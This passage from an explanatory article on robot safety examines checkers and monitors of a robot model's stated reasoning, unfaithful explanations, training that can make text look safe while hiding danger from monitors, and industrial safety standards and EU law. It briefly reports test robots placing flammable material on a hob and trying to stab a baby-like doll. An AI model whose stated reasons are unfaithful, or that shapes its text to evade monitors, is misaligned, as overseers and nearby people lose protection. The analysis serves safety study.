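A checker can also accept the wrong one. Let $p$ be the share of candidates that fulfil the plan, $t$ the share of good candidates that the VLM accepts and $f$ the share of bad ones that it accepts. If the candidates are independent and the robot takes the first accepted one, the chance that this candidate is good is

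$$P = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.2, $t$ is 0.9 and $f$ is 0.1 (all invented). The result is 0.18 / 0.26, or 69%. This is far better than the 20% the robot would achieve by carrying out its first idea, but well below the checker's 90% accuracy, because bad candidates outnumber good ones four to one.

These results depend heavily on the simulator. The experiment ran entirely in simulation, and the software predicted each outcome by running copies of that simulation, so its predictions were about as good as predictions can be. A real robot would need a learned world model or a digital twin (a detailed virtual copy of its surroundings), and either could be wrong about how slippery a plate is. If worse predictions lowered $t$ to 0.8 and raised $f$ to 0.3 in the example above, the chance of a good movement would drop from 69% to 40%. If the virtual copy didn't include a person who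 had just walked in, every candidate movement could look safe.

The experiment measured whether the robot finished its tasks, not whether it moved safely. GPT-4o received only the starting and final pictures, and an arm that swung past someone's face on its way to the basket would produce the same final picture as one that went around. SEAL also uses the plan as its standard, so if the plan is to put a plastic bowl on a hot stove, the method makes the robot better at doing that, even though the bowl would melt.

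Timing is another difficulty. The researchers report an inference time of 347 milliseconds with ten candidates, most of it spent waiting for GPT-4o. Someone walking at 1.5 metres a second covers about half a metre in that time. The approved sequence may then run for much longer before the next check. Hansen and Xu describe a partial remedy in which ER 2 now follows raw video instead of snapshots to catch spills and slips as they happen. This doesn't require ER 2 to state its reasons, but it detects a spill only once it is too late to prevent it.

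SEAL does give the plan a causal role that it might not have had in the policy alone. If an experimenter changed "soup" to "butter" in the plan, the checker would check for a different outcome and select a different movement. This supports a claim in a safety case that the robot usually does what it writes, if the developer has measured how accurate the predictions are on the real machine. The developer would need separate evidence that the written plan is safe.

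### What a monitor of the text can catch

A simpler safeguard is a monitor that reads the robot's text and stops the robot if the text reveals danger. It can't catch dangers that the text doesn't reveal. Suppose a robot is about to take 100 dangerous actions, and its text reveals the danger in 60 of them. A monitor that catches 90% of those 60 would stop 54 actions. Even a perfect monitor would stop only 60, because the text doesn't reveal the danger in the other 40.

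If $N$ is the number of dangerous actions, $c$ the share that the text reveals and $m$ the share of those that the monitor catches, the number it stops is

$$S = N c m$$

Raising $c$ from 60% to 80% while keeping the 90% monitor stops eighteen more actions, compared with six more from replacing that monitor with a perfect one. If a third of the 90% monitor's 54 warnings came after the robot had already struck something, it would have prevented only 36 accidents.

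False alarms also limit how much the monitor helps. Suppose the robot also takes 10,000 harmless actions and the monitor wrongly stops 1% of them. There would be 100 false stops alongside the 54 correct ones, and the people working beside the robot may start to override the monitor.

Real values of $c$ could be much lower than 60%. In Foutter and colleagues' driving scenes with added hazards, even the best model gave a proper response in its text less than a fifth of the time. A monitor that relied on the text would have had little useful information in most of the scenes, though a model that fails to mention a hazard doesn't necessarily drive dangerously.

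The missing cases are also unlikely to be random. A robot that doesn't detect a child will probably fail both to mention the child in its text and to move around them. The text would then lack a warning when the movement is most dangerous. A second model with its own camera might detect the child, but its warning would be based on the image, not on the robot's reasons.

To claim with 95% confidence that the text reveals at least 99% of dangerous actions, a manufacturer must test at least 299 independent dangerous cases and find that the text reveals the danger in every one, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. The manufacturer also needs another way to identify those cases, such as human observers or extra sensors, since it can't use the text to find dangers that the text omits.

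### Explaining an accident afterwards

Accident investigators have the greatest need for explanations that give the real cause of a robot's behavior. A robot that gives the wrong reason for refusing an instruction has still refused, but a wrong explanation of an accident can lead engineers to fix the wrong part. Suppose a driving model brakes for no good reason and its text mentions a speed bump that isn't there. The text is a valuable lead if it caused the braking, but otherwise it will mislead the investigator. The experiments on driving models and robot arms found some text that caused the robot's actions and some that didn't.

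What the robot wrote at the time is much better evidence of why it moved than its answer to a later question, which can't have caused the movement. The model generates that answer from whatever record it receives, and may produce a plausible story about a decision that never affected the arm's movement.

Even the original text can mislead investigators if the recorder saves the wrong version. A robot that writes and moves at the same time may act on an earlier text than the one on the screen. The recorder therefore has to store the text that the action component received, along with the time, camera images, joint readings and motor commands. For a model that uses flow matching, the recorder should also store the random noise used to generate the movement, so that investigators can reproduce it.

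With such a record, investigators can test an explanation by experiment. In an invented example, a robot generates the text "the counter is clear" and puts a pan half over the edge of the counter, and the pan falls on someone's foot. Investigators replay the moment 100 times in simulation with the recorded images and text but new random noise, and the robot puts the pan at the edge 80 times. When they change the text to "the counter is full", it does so 78 times. When they keep the original text but remove a bright reflection from the image, it does so 5 times. This result would suggest that the reflection was the cause and would show that the sentence had little effect.

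The text will rarely be complete enough to explain an accident without the other records. It does not show that a gripper was worn or that a motor responded late. It may also faithfully report reasoning that began from a mistaken premise. In the Cruise accident, a faithful text would have reported a side impact followed by a decision to pull over. Investigators would still have needed the camera images to learn that a woman was under the car.

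Good explanations can help engineers correct a design and revise the safety case for the next design, but they don't help the person already hurt. Before a robot goes into use, its manufacturer can claim at most that the recorder works and that replays have confirmed the robot's stated reasons in a known share of test failures. No published experiment on the robots discussed here has measured that share for real accidents.

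### Should training reward good reasons?

If a model's stated reasons are unreliable, a developer could try to train it to give better ones. Foutter and colleagues used their critic to reward the driving model during training, and more of its texts then passed all five consistency checks. The reward may have made the model's path depend more on its stated reasons, or it may have taught the model to write reasons that fit a path it would have chosen anyway.

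The reward itself can't tell these apart. In simplified form, it is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda C$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ scores the movement, $C$ scores how well the text and movement agree, and $\lambda$ sets how much agreement counts. Suppose a delivery robot writes "leaving a wide gap" and then passes 20 centimetres from a worker. Training can raise $C$ by making the robot leave a wide gap. It can also leave the movement alone and change the text to "passing close to the worker", which at least gives a monitor something to catch. Or the text can become "continuing down the aisle", which is consistent, true and useless as a warning.

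Adding a grader that penalises dangerous-sounding text would make this worse, because it would penalise the accurate sentence about passing close but not the vague one. In the monitor example, suppose such training cut the number of dangerous actions that the text reveals from 60 to 30. The texts would score as safer, but the best possible monitor would stop half as many accidents.

OpenAI is more cautious with its own models. It stated in September 2026 that it keeps automated graders from seeing its models' reasoning, so the graders can't directly reward a model for making that reasoning look good. This helps keep the reasoning useful for monitoring, but it can't guarantee that the reasoning is faithful, because training on results still changes the network that writes it.

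The two versions of Alpamayo offer some evidence that rewarding agreement between text and action helps. The newer version had such a reward and followed its text more closely, although it also differed in other ways. Foutter and colleagues trained one version of a model to reason like an expert and rewarded another only for its path. The first described scenes better, but its text responded to fewer of the added hazards. This difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a model that describes scenes better will also give better warnings.

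The results also suggest that a robot developer who follows OpenAI's restriction might lose less consistency than it seems. Rewarding path accuracy alone, without grading the text, produced nearly half of the total gain in consistency.

Unlike a chatbot's private reasoning, a robot's text may also be a command to another model. A planner might send "pick up the plate" to an action model, and developers have to train the planner to give commands that work. They could grade the command and the resulting movement without grading the longer reasoning that comes before it. The Carnegie Mellon researchers who trained a model to arrange blocks also rewarded reasoning that explained the choice. That may be sensible for improving performance, but it makes the reasoning weaker evidence in a safety case unless someone tests it afterwards by overwriting it.

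## What protects people when the robot's reasoning is wrong?

Factories have for decades protected people from robots without relying on the software that chooses the robots' movements. Engineers add safety functions, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit, and assess their reliability separately from that software. The same approach can protect someone from a robot whose model misreads the scene or generates a false reason for the robot's actions. It works well against collisions and crushing, but does little to stop a robot from gently putting the wrong object in the wrong place.

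### Stopping the robot without the planner

Suppose a laser scanner covers the floor around a robot arm. When someone steps into the scanned area, the scanner signals a safety controller, which stops the motors. The controller is a small computer with a short, fixed program. The signal doesn't pass through the VLA or the planner, so the arm stops even if the plan is wrong.

The scanner and the controller can also fail. ISO 13849, a widely used standard, sorts safety functions into performance levels (PL) by how often they fail dangerously, meaning that they would not work when needed.

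| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| a | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ |
| b | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| c | $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| d | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| e | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |

The standard also grades the design of the function by category. In category 3, no single fault may disable the function, so designers usually build two channels that check each other.

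A separate safety function can make up for a very bad planner. Suppose the planner sends the arm towards a person once every 100 hours, the safety function fails once every million hours, and a daily test finds the fault after 12 hours on average. The safety function is then not working 0.0012% of the time, so the arm reaches someone about once every 8 million hours.

This calculation assumes that the two failures are independent. If the planner and the safety function used the same camera, a dirty lens could cause the robot to approach someone and also keep the safety function from stopping it.

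### What the 2025 robot standard requires

The third edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, came out in February 2025. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the part for robot manufacturers now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition, and that every manufacturer had gaps to close. According to IDEC, a maker of industrial safety equipment, the new edition also has a binding annex on how well these functions must perform, new cybersecurity requirements and a system that classifies robots by the protection they need.

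The old edition required PL d and category 3 for safety-related control in general. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, the new one largely drops this blanket rule and sets a level for each function. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* lists three ways to meet the minimum. One is still PL d with category 3. The other two use safety integrity level (SIL) 2, a rating from the related standard IEC 62061. With SIL 2, the designer must also either use hardware that tolerates one fault or show fewer than $4.43 \times 10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour. Across 1,000 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year, that limit allows fewer than two dangerous failures of a given function per year.

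ISO 10218 doesn't cover a robot that puts the milk away in someone's kitchen. It excludes consumer products, medical robots and service robots in places open to the public (ISO, 2025). A household robot's manufacturer could use the standard's methods, but can't simply cite it as evidence that the robot is safe at home.

### How far away must a person be?

A robot can work near people without touching them if it always stops in time. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* notes that the new edition absorbs the rules for shared workspaces, which used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. In those rules, the required separation is the distance the person and the robot can cover before the robot is still:

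$$S = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + B$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot, $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards the person, $T_r$ is the time the system takes to react, $T_s$ is the time the robot then takes to stop, and $B$ is how far it travels while braking.

Suppose a person and a robot are moving towards each other, the person at 1.6 metres a second and the robot at 1 metre a second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. In those 0.4 seconds, the person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres. The robot covers 0.1 metres before it brakes and 0.15 metres while braking, which brings the total to 0.89 metres. The full calculation adds margins for errors in measuring both positions and for how far an arm could reach past the sensor before being detected. If these came to 0.35 metres, the robot would need 1.24 metres of separation to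 stop in time.

Now suppose the stop has to wait for a reasoning model that takes 2 seconds to answer. The reaction time rises from 0.1 to 2 seconds, and the distance becomes

$$1.6 \times 2.3 + 1 \times 2 + 0.15 = 5.83 \text{ metres}$$

Few kitchens are that long. Slowing the robot down wouldn't help in a room 3 metres long, because the person's movement alone covers 3.68 metres before the robot stops.

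The planner can still take 2 seconds to choose the next task, as long as a faster system handles the stop. The stop feature in Google DeepMind's models has no safety rating, and a manufacturer would also need to measure its full delay, including any connection to a server, before using that delay in the formula.

### When the robot may touch someone

Some robots work so close to people that contact is likely, and the rules then limit how hard the robot can hit. ISO/TS 15066 models the collision as a mass striking a spring. If $F$ is the largest permitted force, $k$ the stiffness of the body part and $\mu$ the combined effective mass, the highest speed is

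$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{k\mu}}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_h} + \frac{1}{m_r}$$

where $m_h$ and $m_r$ are the moving masses of the person and the robot. For a brief blow to the chest, the specification uses a limit of 280 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kg for the person. A robot with 10 kg of moving mass could then strike at up to 0.63 metres a second. With 40 kg of moving mass, the limit falls to 0.40 metres a second.

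These limits apply only if the robot can bounce back freely and the contact is blunt. A person pinned against a wall needs a lower force limit. If the robot is holding a knife, even a light touch can injure someone, so a speed that is safe with an empty gripper no longer is.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Braking and cutting the power is usually the safest response to a fault in a fixed arm, but it makes a two-legged robot fall over. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, points out that most robot standards are written for machines that are bolted down or stable on their own, and do not cover how a humanoid walks.

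As a rough estimate, if a 1.7-metre-tall robot topples like a rigid, uniform pole, its top hits the ground at $\sqrt{3 \times 9.81 \times 1.7}$, or about 7 metres a second. That is more than ten times the chest-contact limit for the lighter arm, and the robot can land on anyone within 1.7 metres.

A humanoid could crouch before cutting its power. If crouching takes 1.5 seconds instead of the 0.3 seconds used above, the separation distance grows from 0.89 to 2.81 metres, even if the robot travels no further. The balance software also has to keep working throughout the crouch, which makes it part of the safety function. This is awkward for a robot like Figure's Helix 02, whose balance layer is a trained network, because its developer would need evidence that the network is reliable enough.

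Other existing standards do not solve this problem. BSI, the British standards body, cites three gaps as reasons for starting a new one: the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing machines, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and the service-robot standard ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* describes other hazards that fixed robots and trucks do not present in the same way, such as the sudden movements a robot makes to recover its balance.

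The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels. In mid-2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft, an early version that experts can still change. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, dates the start to July 2025 in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* and describes a three-year timeline. That would put publication around mid-2028 if there are no delays. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel project to adopt the standard in Europe, which began in January 2026. The draft excludes some dangerous uses, including carrying molten metal or acid.

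A company that puts a humanoid to work before then has to make its own case that the robot stops and falls safely. That case is probably easiest to defend if the robot is fenced off, but fencing removes one of the main reasons for giving a robot a human shape.

### A filter that changes the command as little as possible

A safety filter checks each command and changes it only when it would bring the robot too close to danger. This is more practical than stopping every time someone comes near, which would make a robot almost useless in a busy room. One common kind of filter uses a control barrier function, which represents safety as a number.

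Let $x$ be the state of the robot and its surroundings, and let $h(x)$ be positive when the state is safe and zero at the boundary. The safe set is every state where $h(x) \ge 0$. For a robot hand that must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person, $h$ can be the distance $d$ minus 0.5. The filter requires

$$\dot h(x, u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x)$$

where $u$ is the commanded motion, $\dot h$ is how fast $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that an engineer chooses. The hand may approach quickly while it is far away but has to slow down near the boundary. At the boundary, $h$ is zero and may not fall any further. If the inequality always holds, a robot that starts in the safe set stays there.

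Of all the motions that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to the original command:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{cmd}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x)$$

Suppose $\alpha = 2$ per second and the hand is 0.8 metres from someone standing still, so $h = 0.3$. The hand may then approach at no more than 0.6 metres a second. If the policy commands 1 metre a second towards the person and 0.5 sideways, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.6 and leaves the sideways motion unchanged, regardless of how the policy arrived at that command.

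The filter needs to know where the person is. If the camera overestimates the distance by 0.2 metres, the robot's hand can come within 0.3 metres of the person while the filter calculates 0.5. Engineers can add 0.2 metres to the boundary if they have a reliable limit on the error. This margin doesn't help if the camera misses a toddler completely, because the filter then has no person to calculate a distance from.

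If the person in the example walks towards the hand at 1.6 metres a second, the filter requires the hand to retreat at 1 metre a second. An arm with a wall behind it can't back away, so no available command satisfies the inequality. The guarantee holds only if the filter has accurate distances, a good model of how the robot moves and a command the motors can carry out. To count as a safety function, the sensors and computer behind the filter also need a measured reliability, as a laser scanner does.

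### What DeepMind's run-time guidance does

Google DeepMind added a related feature to Gemini Robotics 2.5. NDTV's *Google Teaches Household Robots To Keep Children And Pets Safe* describes it as "inference-time reasoning guidance" that steers the robot around hazards while it works. In DeepMind's evaluations, it raised safe task completion by 33% around obstacles and 43% near people.

NDTV doesn't explain how the guidance changes a movement, but *OmniGuide* (2026) demonstrates one possible method on π0.5. As the policy turns noise into a planned path, the method nudges the path away from obstacles. In general form, guidance of this kind changes the velocity $v$ at each step to

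$$\tilde v = v - \lambda\,\nabla E$$

where $E$ is a penalty that grows as the planned path gets closer to an obstacle, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the nudge. Suppose the policy would shift one point of the path towards a child's hand at a rate of 0.4, and the guidance pushes it away at 0.3. The point still shifts towards the hand at 0.1. A stronger nudge might reverse this, but the formula alone sets no firm boundary, whereas a working safety filter does.

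*OmniGuide* uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to find the relevant objects and another network to reconstruct the shape of the scene, so a perception error can send the robot the wrong way. The guidance also cut the control rate from 30 to about 15 updates a second on a powerful graphics card. Between updates, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second moves about 11 centimetres at the lower rate and about 5 at the higher one.

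NDTV gives neither a starting rate nor a number of trials, so DeepMind's percentages are hard to interpret. If the robot had completed half of its tasks safely near people, a relative gain of 43% would raise that share to 71.5%, while a gain of 43 percentage points would raise it to 93%.

"Safe task completion" also appears to combine two results, whether the robot finished and whether it avoided harm. In an invented example, a robot finishes 40 of 100 tasks safely, stops without finishing 30 and hits something in 30. With guidance, it finishes 53 safely, stops in 17 and still hits something in 30. Safe completion has risen by about 33%, but collisions haven't fallen. DeepMind's guidance may well have reduced collisions, but a safety case would need the number of collisions reported separately, along with how hard they were.

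### Wrong decisions within every limit

Suppose a robot puts a plastic bowl on a hot stove, and ten minutes later the kitchen is on fire. Every safety function described so far would have allowed this, because the robot moved at 10 centimetres a second and pressed with hardly any force, and nobody was within 3 metres.

The robot could make the same movement with a steel pan of the same shape and weight, and that would be correct. A limit based only on speed, force and distance would have to block both the pan and the bowl, or allow both. Telling them apart requires knowing what the object is made of, whether the stove is hot and what the owner wants, and the safety function was supposed to work without that judgement.

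Engineers can specify in advance which combinations of distance, speed and force are dangerous, whatever the robot's purpose, so they can verify protection against collisions without judging the robot's reasoning. A clear account of the robot's stated reasons matters most for decisions whose movements look harmless, because limits on distance, speed and force would not prevent any harm those decisions cause.

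According to Știrile ProTV, robots in the Robocurve tests put a can of flammable material on a hob and tried to stab a doll that stood in for a baby. The doll was next to a baguette, and the instruction was to stab "the object that isn't the bread". Better limits on force might help with the doll but would not help with the can.

Ordinary engineering can guard against some of a robot's wrong decisions. A stove can switch itself off when it overheats, and a lock can keep the robot out of the knife drawer. A factory can remove flammable materials from the robot's area, and its engineers can list the few objects that a robot sorting brackets will handle. But homes contain far more objects and far more ways to combine them. Each extra restriction also makes the robot less useful, since a robot that can't go near a hot stove can't cook.

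Where no such barrier exists, safety depends partly on the robot's own judgement. Google DeepMind compares its protective layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice should cover holes in the others. The layers include physical safety, operational safety and semantic safety, which concerns the meaning of a situation. In one example, a model watches a scene, identifies electric shock as the danger and calculates that the last chance to intervene is at 3.5 seconds. Such a model could catch some wrong decisions that a speed limit can't. But if it shares its camera and training with the planner, both may miss the same hazard.

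### What testing can show

A manufacturer could try to show by testing alone that its robot rarely makes dangerous decisions. Suppose the robot works for $n$ hours without one. If dangerous decisions happen independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

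A perfect record over 1,000 hours is therefore still consistent with a rate as high as one dangerous decision every 333 hours. To support a claim of less than one dangerous decision per million hours, the least strict limit PL d allows, the robot would need to run for 3 million hours without one. That would take one robot 342 years, running day and night. A fleet of 1,000 could do it in 125 days, but a single dangerous decision would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

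The record also covers only the situations that came up in the test. Suppose a toddler walks up to the robot once every 10,000 hours on average. A 3,000-hour test would have a 74% chance of including no toddler. Running 1,000 robots in the same factory adds hours but few new situations, and a software update that changes the model's behaviour makes earlier results weaker evidence of how the robot will act. The 96% success rate in the Mercedes-Benz pilot doesn't fill this gap because it measures how often the robot finished its job, not how safely it did so.

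Safety functions are easier to test than the robot's reasoning because engineers know what should trigger them. Engineers can place a test object in front of a scanner 3,000 times in a few days, and 3,000 correct stops would put the failure rate below 0.1% per attempt with 95% confidence. They also calculate PL ratings from the known failure rates of switches, relays and processors, and from how the design detects faults. Nobody has a list of everything that could trigger a wrong decision in a kitchen, and a trained network has no parts with known failure rates from which engineers could calculate how often it will misjudge a bowl.

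### What EU law will require

EU law will treat learned safety functions more strictly than other learned software from 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive. Manufacturers must then involve an independent assessment body for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, and for machines with such systems built in, rather than declare compliance on their own.

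This rule does not require outside assessment if a learned network only plans how to pick up cups and an ordinary laser scanner stops the arm, but it probably does if a learned person detector triggers the stop. Lawyers could argue about whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory, so a cautious manufacturer would assume that it does. The rule gives developers a good reason to keep safety functions simple and use machine learning only in the rest of the robot.

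For autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour, the Regulation also requires the control system to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. A safety function can keep the robot inside that space, but keeping it to its task may require judging what it is doing. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. People must also be able to correct the machine at all times.

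The Regulation also requires such a machine, where relevant, to tell its operators "what it is going to do and why". The wording doesn't set a test for whether the stated reason is the real one, so a robot that gives fluent but unfaithful explanations might appear to comply.

Following a recognised standard makes it easier to show compliance. IBF Solutions reports that the EU recognised ISO 10218:2025 on 7 September 2026, but under the outgoing Directive. That recognition doesn't by itself settle whether a robot meets the new Regulation.

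The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which can include learned safety components in products that need outside assessment. Their developers must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep logs, allow human oversight and show that the system is accurate and robust enough. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these requirements for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028. Robot makers may have to meet some of these requirements through machinery law rather than directly under the AI Act, because lawmakers wanted to avoid overlapping assessments.
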